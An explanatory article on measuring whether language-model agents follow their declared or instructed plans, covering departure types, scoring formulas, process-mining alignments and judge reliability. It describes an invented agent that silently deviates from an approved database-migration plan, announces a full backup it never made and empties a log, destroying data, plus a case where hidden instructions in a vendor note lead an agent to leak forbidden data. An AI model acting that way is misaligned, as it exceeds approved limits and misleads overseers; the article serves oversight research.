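# Do Language-Model Agents Do What Their Plans Say?

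## How agents plan, act and depart from a plan

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task through a series of actions. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Such agents repair software, search the web and manage files. Many write a plan before they start, and people or other programs often use the plan to decide whether the agent may go ahead. Plan fidelity is how closely the agent's actions match its plan. It can be low even when the task succeeds, since an agent may get the right result through steps that nobody approved.

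Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the model fills in steps whose order a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent the model directs the process and chooses the tools itself. Because the model has this freedom, we need to check whether an agent kept to its plan.

### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the standard form of the agent's loop, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, and receives the action's result as an observation. In one test, the model had to answer questions with the help of Wikipedia. It might write that it needs to look up a certain person, issue a search command, and get back the first five sentences of the article. If those sentences lack the answer, the model can note this in its next thought and propose another search.

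The mathematics is short, and it explains a good deal of what follows. At step $t$ the agent has a context, the record of everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The agent picks its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the context $c_t$. ReAct expands the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of everything that can be written in language. A thought is an action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$. It only extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, which the model reads when it chooses its next action. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

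These thoughts are a form of chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before an answer or an action. Earlier work had mostly used chain of thought for questions that the model answered from memory. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of wrong answers by hand and attributed 56% of the chain-of-thought failures, but none of the ReAct failures, to invented facts or reasoning. With ReAct, however, the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. The thoughts did seem to help the actions. Accuracy on the same questions fell from 27.4% to 25.7% when the thoughts were removed, a modest difference in a 2022 model.

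*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant agent, treats self-correction as the main purpose of the loop. When an observation contradicts the agent's expectation, the agent can take it into account in its next thought and change course without outside help. The same mechanism lets an agent drift away from a plan after any observation.

### Where the plan sits

Some agents act without a plan. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, note that many early agents took whatever next step looked best. They dropped their measure of plan adherence for one coding agent because its records contained no explicit plan to compare with its actions.

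*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares this bare loop with two arrangements that include a plan, keeping the model and the available actions the same. In the simpler one, called Plan+ReAct, the model writes a plan, the plan goes into the context, and the ordinary loop runs as before. The only change is that the agent now draws its actions from $\pi(a_t \mid p, c_t)$ instead of $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where $p$ is the text of the plan. No variable records which step the agent has reached, and no rule stops it from taking actions that belong to step five before it finishes step two. The plan is a piece of text among file contents, error messages and earlier thoughts. A model trained to follow instructions will often give the plan a lot of weight, but it isn't guaranteed to.

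Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans that developers put in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. They call such a plan "advisory" and expect its influence to weaken as the context fills with other material.

The alternative is to hand the plan to a separate executor, the model or program that turns it into actions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual division of labour. A planner takes the user's objective and produces a structured list of steps; the executor works through the list one step at a time, and can be a simpler and cheaper component than the planner. Oota and colleagues built four versions:

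- A predefined executor follows a fixed list and never replans.
- A sequential executor runs one step, looks at the result and may rewrite the steps that remain.
- A hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and passes them to worker models.
- A search executor tries several candidate plans from a clean start and keeps the attempt that a judging model scores highest.

In the predefined and hierarchical versions, ordinary code tracks the current step and sends out the next one, so the order of the steps no longer depends on what the model attends to.

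Code can guarantee that the executor receives the instruction to test the software, but a model still has to turn that instruction into commands, and it may run the wrong tests. The executor can also use up its allowed actions before it finishes the plan. Oota and colleagues allowed 24 actions for each task in a simulated household. Their hierarchical plans for these tasks averaged between 10 and 13 executable units, and the agents finished every unit in only 30% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model.

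A stricter executor can refuse actions that the plan does not allow yet. *Soteria* (2026) includes the record of a cancellation task in which the model tried to skip a required check. An ordinary loop would have let the call through, but the surrounding program blocked it because the tool was not available at that point in the plan. The program sent back a list of the available actions, and the model then corrected itself.

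### Declared plans, instructed plans and stated intentions

Researchers have tested several different things under the name of a plan, and a mismatch means something different in each case.

Oota and colleagues studied declared plans, which the agent writes itself before or during the task. Because these plans are the agent's own proposals, departures from them are directly relevant to anyone who relies on such proposals. But the plan itself may be at fault, because an agent that plans before opening any files is partly guessing, and some of its steps may turn out to be impossible or pointless.

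An instructed plan comes from the developer or the user, usually in the prompt. Liu and colleagues studied SWE-agent, which repairs software bugs and has standing instructions with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Because researchers control an instructed plan, they can delete a phase or swap two of them and see what the agent does. Liu and colleagues did this across 21,120 runs and eight plan settings. Such experiments are much less clean when the agent makes up a new plan each time. Experiments on instructed plans, however, measure something closer to obedience. An agent can also match a plan without having used it, since agents that received no plan still went through several of the same phases, presumably out of habits from training.

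Agents also write a line before a single action, such as "now I will run the tests". This stated intention covers only the next action. The agent receives no new observation between the sentence and the action, so a change in circumstances cannot explain a mismatch. An agent that reliably does the next thing it announces may still no longer be following its overall plan forty actions later. Stated intentions are not always distinct from declared plans. For example, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts of the form "I need to search x, find y, then find z", which is a small declared plan in the place of a stated intention.

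### Kinds of departure

To compare a plan with what happened, an observer needs the execution trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the results the agent observed. The observer also needs to divide the plan into plan units, which are steps or subgoals that can be checked against the trace.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's database to a new format. The agent declares this plan, and the user approves it:

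1. Back up the full database.
2. Check that the backup restores correctly.
3. Rehearse the migration on a copy.
4. Migrate the live database.
5. Run the full test suite.

The trace, invented here for illustration, looks like this:

| Action | What the agent wrote just before | What it did | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Backing up the database." | Exported the customer and order tables but left out the activity log | Substitutes a partial backup for unit 1 |
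| 2 | "Running the migration." | Started migrating the live database, which failed because the disk was full | Skips unit 2 and starts unit 4 before unit 3 |
| 3 | Nothing | Emptied the activity log to free space | Adds an improvised step |
| 4 | "Retrying the migration." | Migrated the live database | Completes unit 4 |
| 5 | Nothing | Ran the migration on a copy | Carries out unit 3 too late |
| 6 | "The full suite takes six hours, so I will run only the customer and order tests." | Ran those tests | Substitutes for part of unit 5, after saying so |

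A skipped step is a plan unit with no counterpart in the trace, such as the restore check that the agent planned but never ran. Liu and colleagues show a real case in which SWE-agent read some files, edited the code and submitted its patch without reproducing the bug or validating the fix. The patch did not resolve the issue.

A reordered step is one the agent does out of the planned order. Whether this matters depends on why the plan had that order. Rehearsing a migration after the live one serves no purpose, though a simple checklist would count the rehearsal as done. In another of Liu and colleagues' traces, the agent spent four actions trying to reproduce a bug before it had explored the code, and that attempt also failed.

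A substituted step replaces the planned action with a similar-looking one. Substitutions are hard to spot because an action still appears where the plan calls for one. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used such substitutions to build test cases for monitoring tools, although they planted the changes themselves and measured departures from a written specification rather than from an agent's plan. In one example, a program meant to score answers by exact match scores them by similarity of meaning instead. The program still runs and passes its existing tests, but its scores now measure something different.

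Added steps are actions that match no plan unit. The agent improvises some in response to an observation, as when it emptied the log. Others may come from habit; Liu and colleagues mention an agent that opened a pull request, a formal proposal to merge its changes, when the plan had ended with validation. Most added steps are harmless, because plans rarely spell out every movement. In Oota and colleagues' household tasks, an agent planned to take a mug from the countertop and had to visit two countertops to find it. The extra visit did not break the plan, but a measure that only counted extra actions would treat it the same as emptying the log.

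Any of these changes can be announced or silent. In an announced revision, the agent states the change of plan before acting on it, as at action 6. Yao and colleagues give an example from cooking: "I don't have salt, so let me use soy sauce and pepper instead". Jia and colleagues allow for such revisions in their definition of plan adherence, which compares the agent's actions with the planned or replanned steps, so an announced revision changes the standard the agent has to meet. After a silent departure, the old standard still applies and the trace does not meet it. In the invented trace, actions 1, 3 and 5 and the skipped check are silent departures. Because of the note before action 1, a reader who saw only the notes would also wrongly believe that a full backup existed.

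Announcing a departure from the plan does not give the agent permission to make it. If the user has gone to lunch, the agent carries on before they can read its note before action 6, and they receive a partial test run after approving a full one. An unannounced departure is not necessarily unwise, but here it was plainly harmful. The backup lacked the activity log and the agent then emptied that log, so the data is gone, although neither action alone would have destroyed it. The skipped restore check might have revealed the gap in time.

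### Why approval depends on fidelity

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways for developers to keep a person involved: approval before each consequential action, review of results afterwards, and agents that run freely until a warning sign makes them stop and ask. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval during the run in 15 of 21 production systems, mostly as a prompt for each command. One request to reorganise some code can set off dozens of prompts, and people get tired and start clicking yes without reading.

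Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss a violation when the action itself looks permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to send a file containing data the user had forbidden it to share. The sending step uses a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name, so it passes every check.

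Reviewing a whole plan partly addresses both complaints, because the reviewer makes one decision and can see how the steps fit together. Coding agents now offer this as a standard feature. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode in which Google's agent can read files and propose a strategy but can change only its own plans. One of its examples is a database migration. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a similar mode in Claude Code that normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan.

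Someone who approves a plan infers that the agent's actions will be acceptable because the plan is. That inference holds only if the actions carry out the plan and the plan is specific enough to settle what the reviewer cares about. Wang and colleagues point out that abstract plans are easy to read but leave out fine detail. The user in the invented example made a sensible decision to approve a plan with a tested backup and a rehearsal before the live migration, but the agent did something else, which the approval did not cover.

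Checks during execution can catch some departures from a plan. After approving a plan in Claude Code, the user can review each edit by hand or switch to a mode in which a second model screens the agent's actions. Anthropic says this screen blocks production migrations and the irreversible destruction of existing files by default, so it might well stop an agent that tried to empty a live log. It would not catch the missing restore check, because it examines only actions that the agent attempts. To notice a skipped step, someone has to compare the trace with the plan.

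## Matching a written plan to a record of actions

To compare a trace with a plan, researchers have to find the plan, split it into units, discard text that names no action, label the actions in the trace, decide which action carries out which unit, and turn the matches into a score. They make different choices at each step, and these choices often affect the result more than the scoring formula does.

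### Finding the plan and splitting it into units

Researchers already have the plan when they instruct the agent to follow it. Liu and colleagues abbreviate the four phases of theirs to N (navigation), R (reproduction), P (patch) and V (validation). A declared plan is harder to identify, because it is somewhere in a long trace and the agent may have written several. Jia and colleagues use a judge, a language model with written scoring instructions, to find it. The judge treats the first section labelled as a plan as the initial plan and later ones as replans. If there are no such sections, it may infer a plan from the agent's thinking or a to-do list, and if it can't, it must report that there is no plan. It is not allowed to fill gaps in the plan from the steps the agent executed, because the plan could then match the actions only because it was derived from them.

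Splitting a plan into units requires choosing a level of detail. Oota and colleagues show a household plan with two subgoals: acquire a pepper shaker (go to the countertop, take the shaker) and place it in a drawer (go to the drawer, open it, put the shaker in). They count the lowest-level steps, so this plan has five units. An agent that did everything except put the shaker in the drawer would complete four of the five units but only one of the two subgoals.

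Plan text that no action could confirm has to be left out of the comparison. For example, the last of SWE-agent's standing instructions is to think about edge cases, which none of the four letters covers. Oota and colleagues filter out such text automatically by treating any unit without an executable action as unscorable. They exclude traces with no scorable units and report them separately. This is reasonable, but it makes the test easier for vague plans, because a plan with one concrete step and five vague intentions needs only one match. Some steps are also borderline, such as the opening of one of their sample plans, "Look around and identify the location of a pillow", which could fit a visit to any piece of furniture, or no action at all.

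### Labelling and matching the actions

A trace consists of commands such as opening a file or running a script, and the same command can serve different parts of a plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, developed the labelling method on which Liu and colleagues later built. Their program first breaks up composite actions, since agents often bundle several commands into one. It then labels each command by the file it touches and by what came before:

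- Editing an ordinary source file counts as patching.
- Editing a test file counts as validation if the agent has already patched something. Before any patch it counts as localisation, which means finding the fault.
- Running tests follows the same before-and-after rule.
- Reading or searching files counts as localisation, except that reading a test file after a patch counts as validation.
- Anything else, such as submitting the finished patch, gets the label "general".

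Two of the authors and the language model GPT-5 independently labelled each kind of action, and the two authors then met to settle disagreements and arrive at these rules.

Liu and colleagues made reproduction a separate phase and distinguished tests the agent writes from tests already in the repository. In one of their traces, the agent read the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, patched the file, took three steps to validate the patch, patched again to handle corner cases and re-ran the test. Merging neighbouring actions with the same label turns these nine actions into $N\,R_2\,P\,V_3\,P\,V$.

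Matching is easy once every action has a letter. It is harder for Oota and colleagues because their plan units are ordinary sentences. Their program compares the intent and target of each unit with those of each action, using separate rules for each set of tasks. For example, "Take mug from countertop" should match the action "take mug 1 from countertop 2".

The program also has to choose between possible matches. A greedy program would work down the plan and give each unit the next action that fits. Suppose the plan is A B C D and the trace is B C D A. The greedy program gives A the last action and then has nothing left for B, C and D. Oota and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the best overall assignment out of the best assignments for shorter stretches. In its simplest form, let $L(i,j)$ be the largest number of matches between the first $i$ units and the first $j$ actions,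 keeping both in order. Then

$$L(i,j)=\max\{L(i-1,j),\; L(i,j-1),\; L(i-1,j-1)+m(i,j)\}$$

where $m(i,j)$ is 1 if action $j$ fits unit $i$ and 0 if it does not. For the trace B C D A this gives three matches and singles out A as the step in the wrong place.

### The compliance formulas

Liu and colleagues compute three fractions and combine them. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ the number of those phases, and $S$ the set of phases that appear anywhere in the trace.

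Plan phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occurred at least once:

$$PPC=\frac{|\Phi\cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

Plan order compliance uses $i_k$, the position in the trace at which phase $k$ first occurs:

$$POC=\frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1,\ldots,i_m)}{m}$$

LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising numbers that can be picked from left to right, skipping some if necessary. In the failed repair mentioned earlier, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before exploring the code, so the first occurrences of N, R, P and V were at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. One longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so LIS is 3 and order compliance is 3/4.

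Plan phase fidelity falls when the trace contains phases that the plan does not mention:

$$PPF=\frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi\cup S|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean:

$$PC=(PPC\cdot POC\cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Liu and colleagues chose a geometric mean so that a good result on one measure could not make up for a bad one on another, but it only partly prevents this. The failed repair above scores 1 for phases, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a high overall score of 0.91 even though the agent started in the wrong place.

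A skipped phase lowers the overall score more, because it still counts in $m$ and so reduces order compliance as well as phase compliance. An agent that navigated, patched and submitted, with no reproduction or validation, scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. An agent that carried out all four phases in exactly the reverse order would get 1, 0.25 and 1, which is also 0.63 overall, so the separate fractions are needed to tell such cases apart.

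The definitions also imply that order compliance can never exceed phase compliance. Liu and colleagues report one pair of averages that breaks this rule, 0.77 for order and 0.72 for phases, so the table or the code probably contains an error.

Phase fidelity counts the kinds of extra phase, not how often each occurs. An agent that runs the repository's existing tests outside the plan gets 4/5 whether it runs them once or fifty times. Actions labeled "general" apparently don't count, because submitting a patch has that label and some groups of runs still average a fidelity of 1.00.

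The formulas can also apply to other kinds of work. Liu and colleagues suggest, as an example, a scientific agent whose phases are observation, research, hypothesis, experiment and analysis. The arithmetic would stay the same, but someone would have to write new labelling rules.

### The strict rule and alignments

Oota and colleagues also use a pass-or-fail rule. A trace passes only if their program can match every scorable unit in the declared order. In the notation above, a plan of $K$ units and a trace of $n$ actions must have $L(K,n)=K$. Other actions may come between the matched ones. Some plans list competing alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or else on the countertop. Oota and colleagues also report pass rates for these plans, but caution that the rates are not directly comparable with those for a single ordered plan.

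This rule suits a person who approved a plan and wants to know whether all of it happened, but longer plans are more likely to fail it. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each unit, independently of the others, it will pass 59% of the time with five units and 35% with ten. Oota and colleagues find that pass rates fall as plans get longer, but that alone doesn't show that agents become less reliable at each step.

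Businesses had a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. Process mining is the study of the event logs that company software keeps, such as the steps an order goes through between receipt and payment. One branch, conformance checking, compares the log with a model of how the process should run. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, describes doing this by replaying the logged events on the model. Adriansyah's doctoral thesis, *Aligning observed and modeled behavior* (2014), is about a technique called alignments, which *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) still describes as the state of the art.

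An alignment goes through the trace and the model side by side, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. If an action fits a step that the model allows at that point, both advance together. This is a synchronous move. An action with no place in the model is a log move, and a required step with no action in the trace is a model move. Under the default costs in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020), a match costs 0 and each log or model move costs 1. The algorithm searches for the cheapest alignment and converts its cost into a fitness between 0 and 1:

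$$\text{fitness}=1-\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest alignment}}{\text{cost of the worst case}}$$

For a plan that is a plain list, this reduces to something simple. In the worst case nothing matches, and the cost is $K+n$. The cheapest alignment leaves $K-L$ units and $n-L$ actions without a partner, where $L$ is short for $L(K,n)$. So

$$\text{fitness}=1-\frac{K+n-2L}{K+n}=\frac{2L}{K+n}$$

The strict rule and the alignment therefore depend on the same count of matches. The strict rule tests only whether $L$ equals $K$, while fitness also drops as the trace gets longer. An agent that carried out a four-unit plan perfectly in 40 individual commands would have a fitness of 8/44, or 0.18. Getting a sensible fitness value for an agent's trace requires first merging or dropping routine commands.

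Analysts can change the default costs in conformance checking. The cost function in *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) can assign a separate cost to each possible move, so a company could set a cost of ten for a missing backup and close to zero for opening a file. Process analysts usually draw the model as a Petri net rather than a list. A Petri net is a diagram that tracks which steps may come next, and it can include loops, choices and steps that may happen in either order.

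### One example under three rules

Take the plan A B C D and the trace A X C D. The agent did something else where B should have been.

Under the compliance formulas, three of the four planned phases occurred, so phase compliance is 0.75. Their first positions are 1, 3 and 4, which all rise, so order compliance is 3/4, or 0.75. The plan and the trace together contain five kinds of phase, so fidelity is 4/5, or 0.8. The overall score is

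$$(0.75\times0.75\times0.8)^{1/3}\approx0.77$$

The alignment with the lowest total penalty matches A, C and D, and adds a penalty of 1 each for the extra X and the missing B. The worst case would be four log moves and four model moves, for a total penalty of 8, so fitness is $1-2/8=0.75$. Under the strict rule, the result is a fail because B has no match.

Some variations on the trace show where the methods disagree. The table treats every letter as a separate action, with no merging of repeats.

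| Trace | What happened | Geometric mean | Alignment fitness | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A X C D | X in place of B | 0.77 | 0.75 | Fail |
| A C D | B skipped | 0.83 | 0.86 | Fail |
| A C B D | B and C swapped | 0.91 | 0.75 | Fail |
| A X B C D | One extra action | 0.93 | 0.89 | Pass |
| A B B B C D | B tried three times | 1.00 | 0.80 | Pass |
| A B C D C | C repeated at the end | 1.00 | 0.89 | Pass |

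Both graded scores are higher for the agent that skipped B than for the agent that did X instead. That ranking may be right if X was a dangerous improvisation, but it is backwards if X was an honest attempt to achieve the purpose of B another way.

If the matching rule accepts X as another way of doing B, the scores in the first row become 1.00, 1.00 and a pass, even though the agent's behaviour and the formulas have not changed.

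This happens with real labelling rules. Suppose an agent navigates, reproduces the bug, patches it and then checks the patch by running the repository's existing tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues would have labelled the last action validation, but Liu and colleagues label it regression testing, which lies outside the standard plan. The run therefore has three planned phases and one extra, and it scores 0.77, the same as A X C D. If we use Liu, Chen and colleagues' rule for that one action, the run scores 1.00. Both rules are defensible. The standard plan tells the agent to write new tests, but a developer who only wanted to know whether the agent had checked its patch would probably count running the existing ones.

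Jia and colleagues prefer model judges partly because, according to findings they cite, rigid comparison with a reference path penalises valid runs that take another route. Liu and colleagues object that such judges are expensive and may give unstable scores. A judge also still needs a matching rule in its instructions. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, an agent planned to find a climate report with its search tool but instead opened a file at a path it had not looked up. Under their instructions, this is a failure of adherence, as is leaving out any planned tool call, whatever the effect on the final answer.

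### Retries, extra actions and replanning

The compliance formulas ignore retries because they use only whether a phase occurred and where it first occurred. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a run in which the agent edited a file line by line and then repeated a failed edit twice, all of which merging reduces to a single stretch of patching. The strict rule also ignores retries, because it treats them as extra actions. Alignments add a penalty for each repetition unless the model contains a loop. In an example from *I Will Survive* (2022), the model allows an activity only once, so its second occurrence counts as a log move.

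Whether extra actions should cost anything depends on why the plan matters. Montesino Valle and Cashmore, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Plan Execution*, faced this question when they trained agents to follow routes across a grid. They compared states (the squares an agent occupied) and not actions. With $S_p$ for the planned states and $S_e$ for the states the agent actually visited, they used two measures:

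$$\Gamma_p=\frac{|S_p\cap S_e|}{|S_p|},\qquad \Gamma_n=\frac{|S_e\setminus S_p|}{|S_e|}$$

$\Gamma_p$ is the share of planned states that the agent reached, and $\Gamma_n$, for which lower is better, is the share of its visited states that were not in the plan. The two measures conflict once something forces the agent off its plan. In Montesino Valle and Cashmore's illustration, one path goes back for every square it missed, so it reaches all the planned states, but half of the states it visits are off the plan. Another path rejoins the route further along. It reaches only 60% of the planned states, and 40% of the states it visits are off the plan. They would want full coverage from a robot searching for fires, and few detours from one that shares a space with other robots and has agreed its route with them. They conclude that the choice has to be made separately for each domain, and the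 same is true for language-model agents. Extra actions matter much more when an agent has access to a live database than when it is looking for a mug.

Replanning is harder to handle because it changes the plan against which the trace is measured. The formulas of Liu and colleagues measure the trace against the plan in the prompt, even if the agent gave a good reason for changing course. The strict rule likewise measures the trace against the declared steps. An alignment would need a new model from the moment the plan changed.

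Jia and colleagues compare each version of a plan with the actions the agent takes before the next version. One of their research agents replans after at most four tool calls, so each of its plans is compared with only a few actions. To score 3 on their scale of 0 to 3, an agent must explicitly justify any deviation from the plan, and the deviation must have an unforeseen, external cause. Oota and colleagues use a separate judge for plan adherence, which ignores retries and extra actions unless they replace or block a planned unit. After the agent explicitly revises its plan, the judge scores it against the revised plan.

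Scoring against the revised plan is fairer to an agent that learns something on the way, but an agent that rewrites its remaining plan before every step will almost always follow it. This may partly explain why Oota and colleagues' sequential executor, which can revise the remaining steps after each result, completed 100% of its planned units on household tasks. Someone who approved the original plan would also want to know how much of it the agent followed, which requires keeping that plan and scoring the trace against it as well.

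### What a high score can hide

Labels cover categories of action, so they don't show when an agent substitutes one action for another in the same category. Under the phase rules, any edit to application code counts as a patch, even an edit to the wrong file. Any new test the agent runs after the patch counts as validation, even if the test could not fail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that working at the level of phases may leave out fine-grained actions, but argue that it captures the stages that matter for compliance.

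An agent can also use the right tool but give it the wrong inputs, called arguments. Oota and colleagues' program would detect some of these errors, because it compares targets as well as intents. But it checks only structure, not whether an action worked. In one of their sample traces, the agent issues the command "put pillow 1 on sofa 1" and then "move pillow 1 to sofa 1", presumably because the first command had no effect. Either command could match the planned step of putting the pillow on the sofa. If the agent had stopped after the first, the step might still have counted as done.

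Jia and colleagues score arguments separately, under tool calling. In their example, an agent searches for "salary" when the task is to find the 2024 US base pay bands at a particular job level. The search may follow the plan exactly, so plan adherence can be high while the tool-calling score is low. Process mining can combine the two in one score. *CoCoMoT* (2021) attaches data values to each event and relies on the cost function to distinguish a matching step with correct values from one with incorrect values. A backup of the wrong tables could then count as a partial match. Someone would still have to specify the correct tables in advance, which agents' plans often don't do.

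Departures late in a run can also go undetected. In the earlier trace $N\,R_2\,P\,V_3\,P\,V$, the agent patched the file a second time and re-ran its test. If it had submitted straight after the second patch, all four phases would still have occurred, with their first occurrences in order, so the compliance score would have remained 1.00 even though the final code was untested. The strict rule would also have passed the run, because it treats the second patch as an extra action. An alignment would have penalized that patch, but it would penalize a harmless one equally.

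All of these gaps affect the invented database migration described earlier, with its partial backup and emptied activity log. A lenient labeller would count the partial backup and partial test run as the planned steps. Four of the five planned units then occur, three of them in order, with one kind of extra action, giving a compliance score of 0.74 and an alignment fitness of 0.55. A strict labeller would treat both partial steps as new kinds of action, which lowers the scores to 0.37 and 0.18. Under either labelling, emptying the log counts as one unplanned step, and both methods would have applied the same penalty if the agent had only checked how much disk space was free.

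## How far the measurements can be trusted

All of these scores depend on decisions about what counts as a plan step and which action carried it out. A language model or a set of rules can get those decisions wrong, so researchers usually check them against human judgments. That check works only to the extent that people agree with each other.

### A language model as the judge

The plan-adherence judge in Jia and colleagues' Goal-Plan-Action framework must cite where in the trace each departure from the plan occurred and then give a score from 0 to 3. A 3 allows only departures that the agent justified. A 0 means the agent omitted, reordered or replaced several steps and made no real attempt to explain why. The instructions describe 1 and 2 together, as runs that mostly followed the plan and whose lapses have a plausible explanation, so the judge has to decide for itself how to distinguish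 them.

Jia and colleagues ran the judge on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on traces of a web-research agent from the AI company Hugging Face. Experts had marked the errors in these traces for an earlier dataset, and Jia and colleagues sorted those errors by type. They used about half of the traces to develop the judge's instructions and kept 59 for the test, which contained 281 marked errors, including 65 failures of adherence. The judge caught 58 of the 65, a recall of 0.89. Its precision was only 0.52, so nearly half of its flags counted as false alarms.

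The judge's low precision probably has more to do with the blurry line between departing from a plan and making some other mistake than with incomplete human annotations, which is the explanation Jia and colleagues give. They found real errors in the judge's output that the experts had missed, and they expect the true precision to be higher because such finds count as false alarms. But the published figures suggest that the false alarms were errors the experts had marked. The reported accuracy of 0.787 matches, to within rounding, a calculation over the 281 marked errors alone. The judge caught 58 adherence errors and correctly left 163 other errors alone, or 221 out of 281. If accuracy was calculated this way, the 53 false alarms are marked errors that the annotators filed under another type, such as a poor choice of tool, and any error the experts had missed was left out of the count.

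The adherence judge's precision was 0.75 for high-impact errors and 0.26 for medium-impact errors. Jia and colleagues recommend using it for debugging, where a person reviews every flag. It would be a poor choice for rejecting runs automatically.

The overall scores look more reliable than the individual flags. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores for the same traces. Repeated runs also gave similar results. Over five runs per trace, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the judge is stable, but it could still overlook the same skipped step in every run. All of these traces came from one agent design that labels its plans clearly, so the judge might do worse with an agent that plans in loose prose.

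Recall also depends on who decides whether the judge has caught an error. For the figures above, people checked the judge's output by hand. When Jia and colleagues had another language model do the checking instead, the share of tool-calling errors counted as caught fell from 97% to 79%, even though the judge's instructions were the same.

A judge can also get high recall just by flagging many runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no evidence of them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, and flagged the corresponding clean runs at the same rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs.

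The adherence judge does have real discriminating power by this standard. On the count above, it flagged 89% of the adherence errors and 25% of the other errors. But a false-alarm rate of 25% is enough to distort any overall rate that a judge reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of commercial transaction agents, mentions a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose a judge flags a share $q$ of all cases, catches a share $r$ of the real faults and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. Then

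$$\text{true share of faults}=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

For the adherence judge, $q$ is 0.395, $r$ is 0.892 and $f$ is 0.245, so the correction lowers the apparent share from 40% to 23%. The correction is guaranteed to give the right answer here because $r$ and $f$ come from the same data. For a new agent, it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates, and checking this requires labelling some of the new agent's traces by hand.

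Two judges of plan adherence may measure different things. Oota and colleagues use the same 0-to-3 scale as Jia and colleagues, but they wrote their own instructions. They measure the order of steps separately, so their adherence instructions don't mention it. An agent that completed every step in reverse order could get a 3 from their judge and close to 0 from Jia and colleagues' judge.

### Rules compared with people

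Rules give the same answer every time, but they can be consistently wrong. Researchers often measure how well a program's labels match a person's with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters each label 90% of traces "followed", they will agree on about 82% of traces even if they never look at them. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is 1 when the raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

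Liu and colleagues checked their program's phase labels on 320 actions. They sampled 20 runs from each of four models and took the first action in each of the four phases. Two of the researchers labelled these actions without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the two researchers and the program was 0.99 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

This is impressive, but the sample was probably easy to label. The program's own labels presumably determined which action was the first of each phase. If so, the sample contained no actions that the program had labelled as regression testing or "general", the labels a person would be most likely to dispute. It would also have missed any validation step that the program had failed to recognise.

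The result was very different when Oota and colleagues checked their strict rule, which requires every scorable step to occur in the declared order. Two annotators independently read 100 traces from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and judged whether the agent had followed the structure of its plan. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.35. The annotators gave the same verdict on 71 of the 100 traces, but their kappa implies that about 55 matches would be expected by chance.

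With 100 traces, each of these kappas could easily be off by 0.2, so the program agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the program has no systematic bias. But kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements, so a program stricter than both annotators could still get these figures.

The pillow task mentioned earlier shows how readers might disagree. The agent planned to find one pillow and put it on the sofa, then do the same with a second. It found both pillows on the same armchair and tried to take both. It put the first on the sofa and went back to the armchair for the second, which it no longer needed to search for. One reader could count the return to the armchair as the planned search, while another could say that the search never happened. Under the strict rule, they would give opposite verdicts on the whole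 trace.

People rarely disagree about broad phases, because the labels leave out details such as which file the agent edited. The two kappas also come from different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked people to label one action, whereas Oota and colleagues asked for a verdict on a whole trace, which one disputed step can reverse. If two people agree on each step 95% of the time, and agreement on one step is independent of agreement on the others, they will agree on every step of a six-step plan only 74% of the time.

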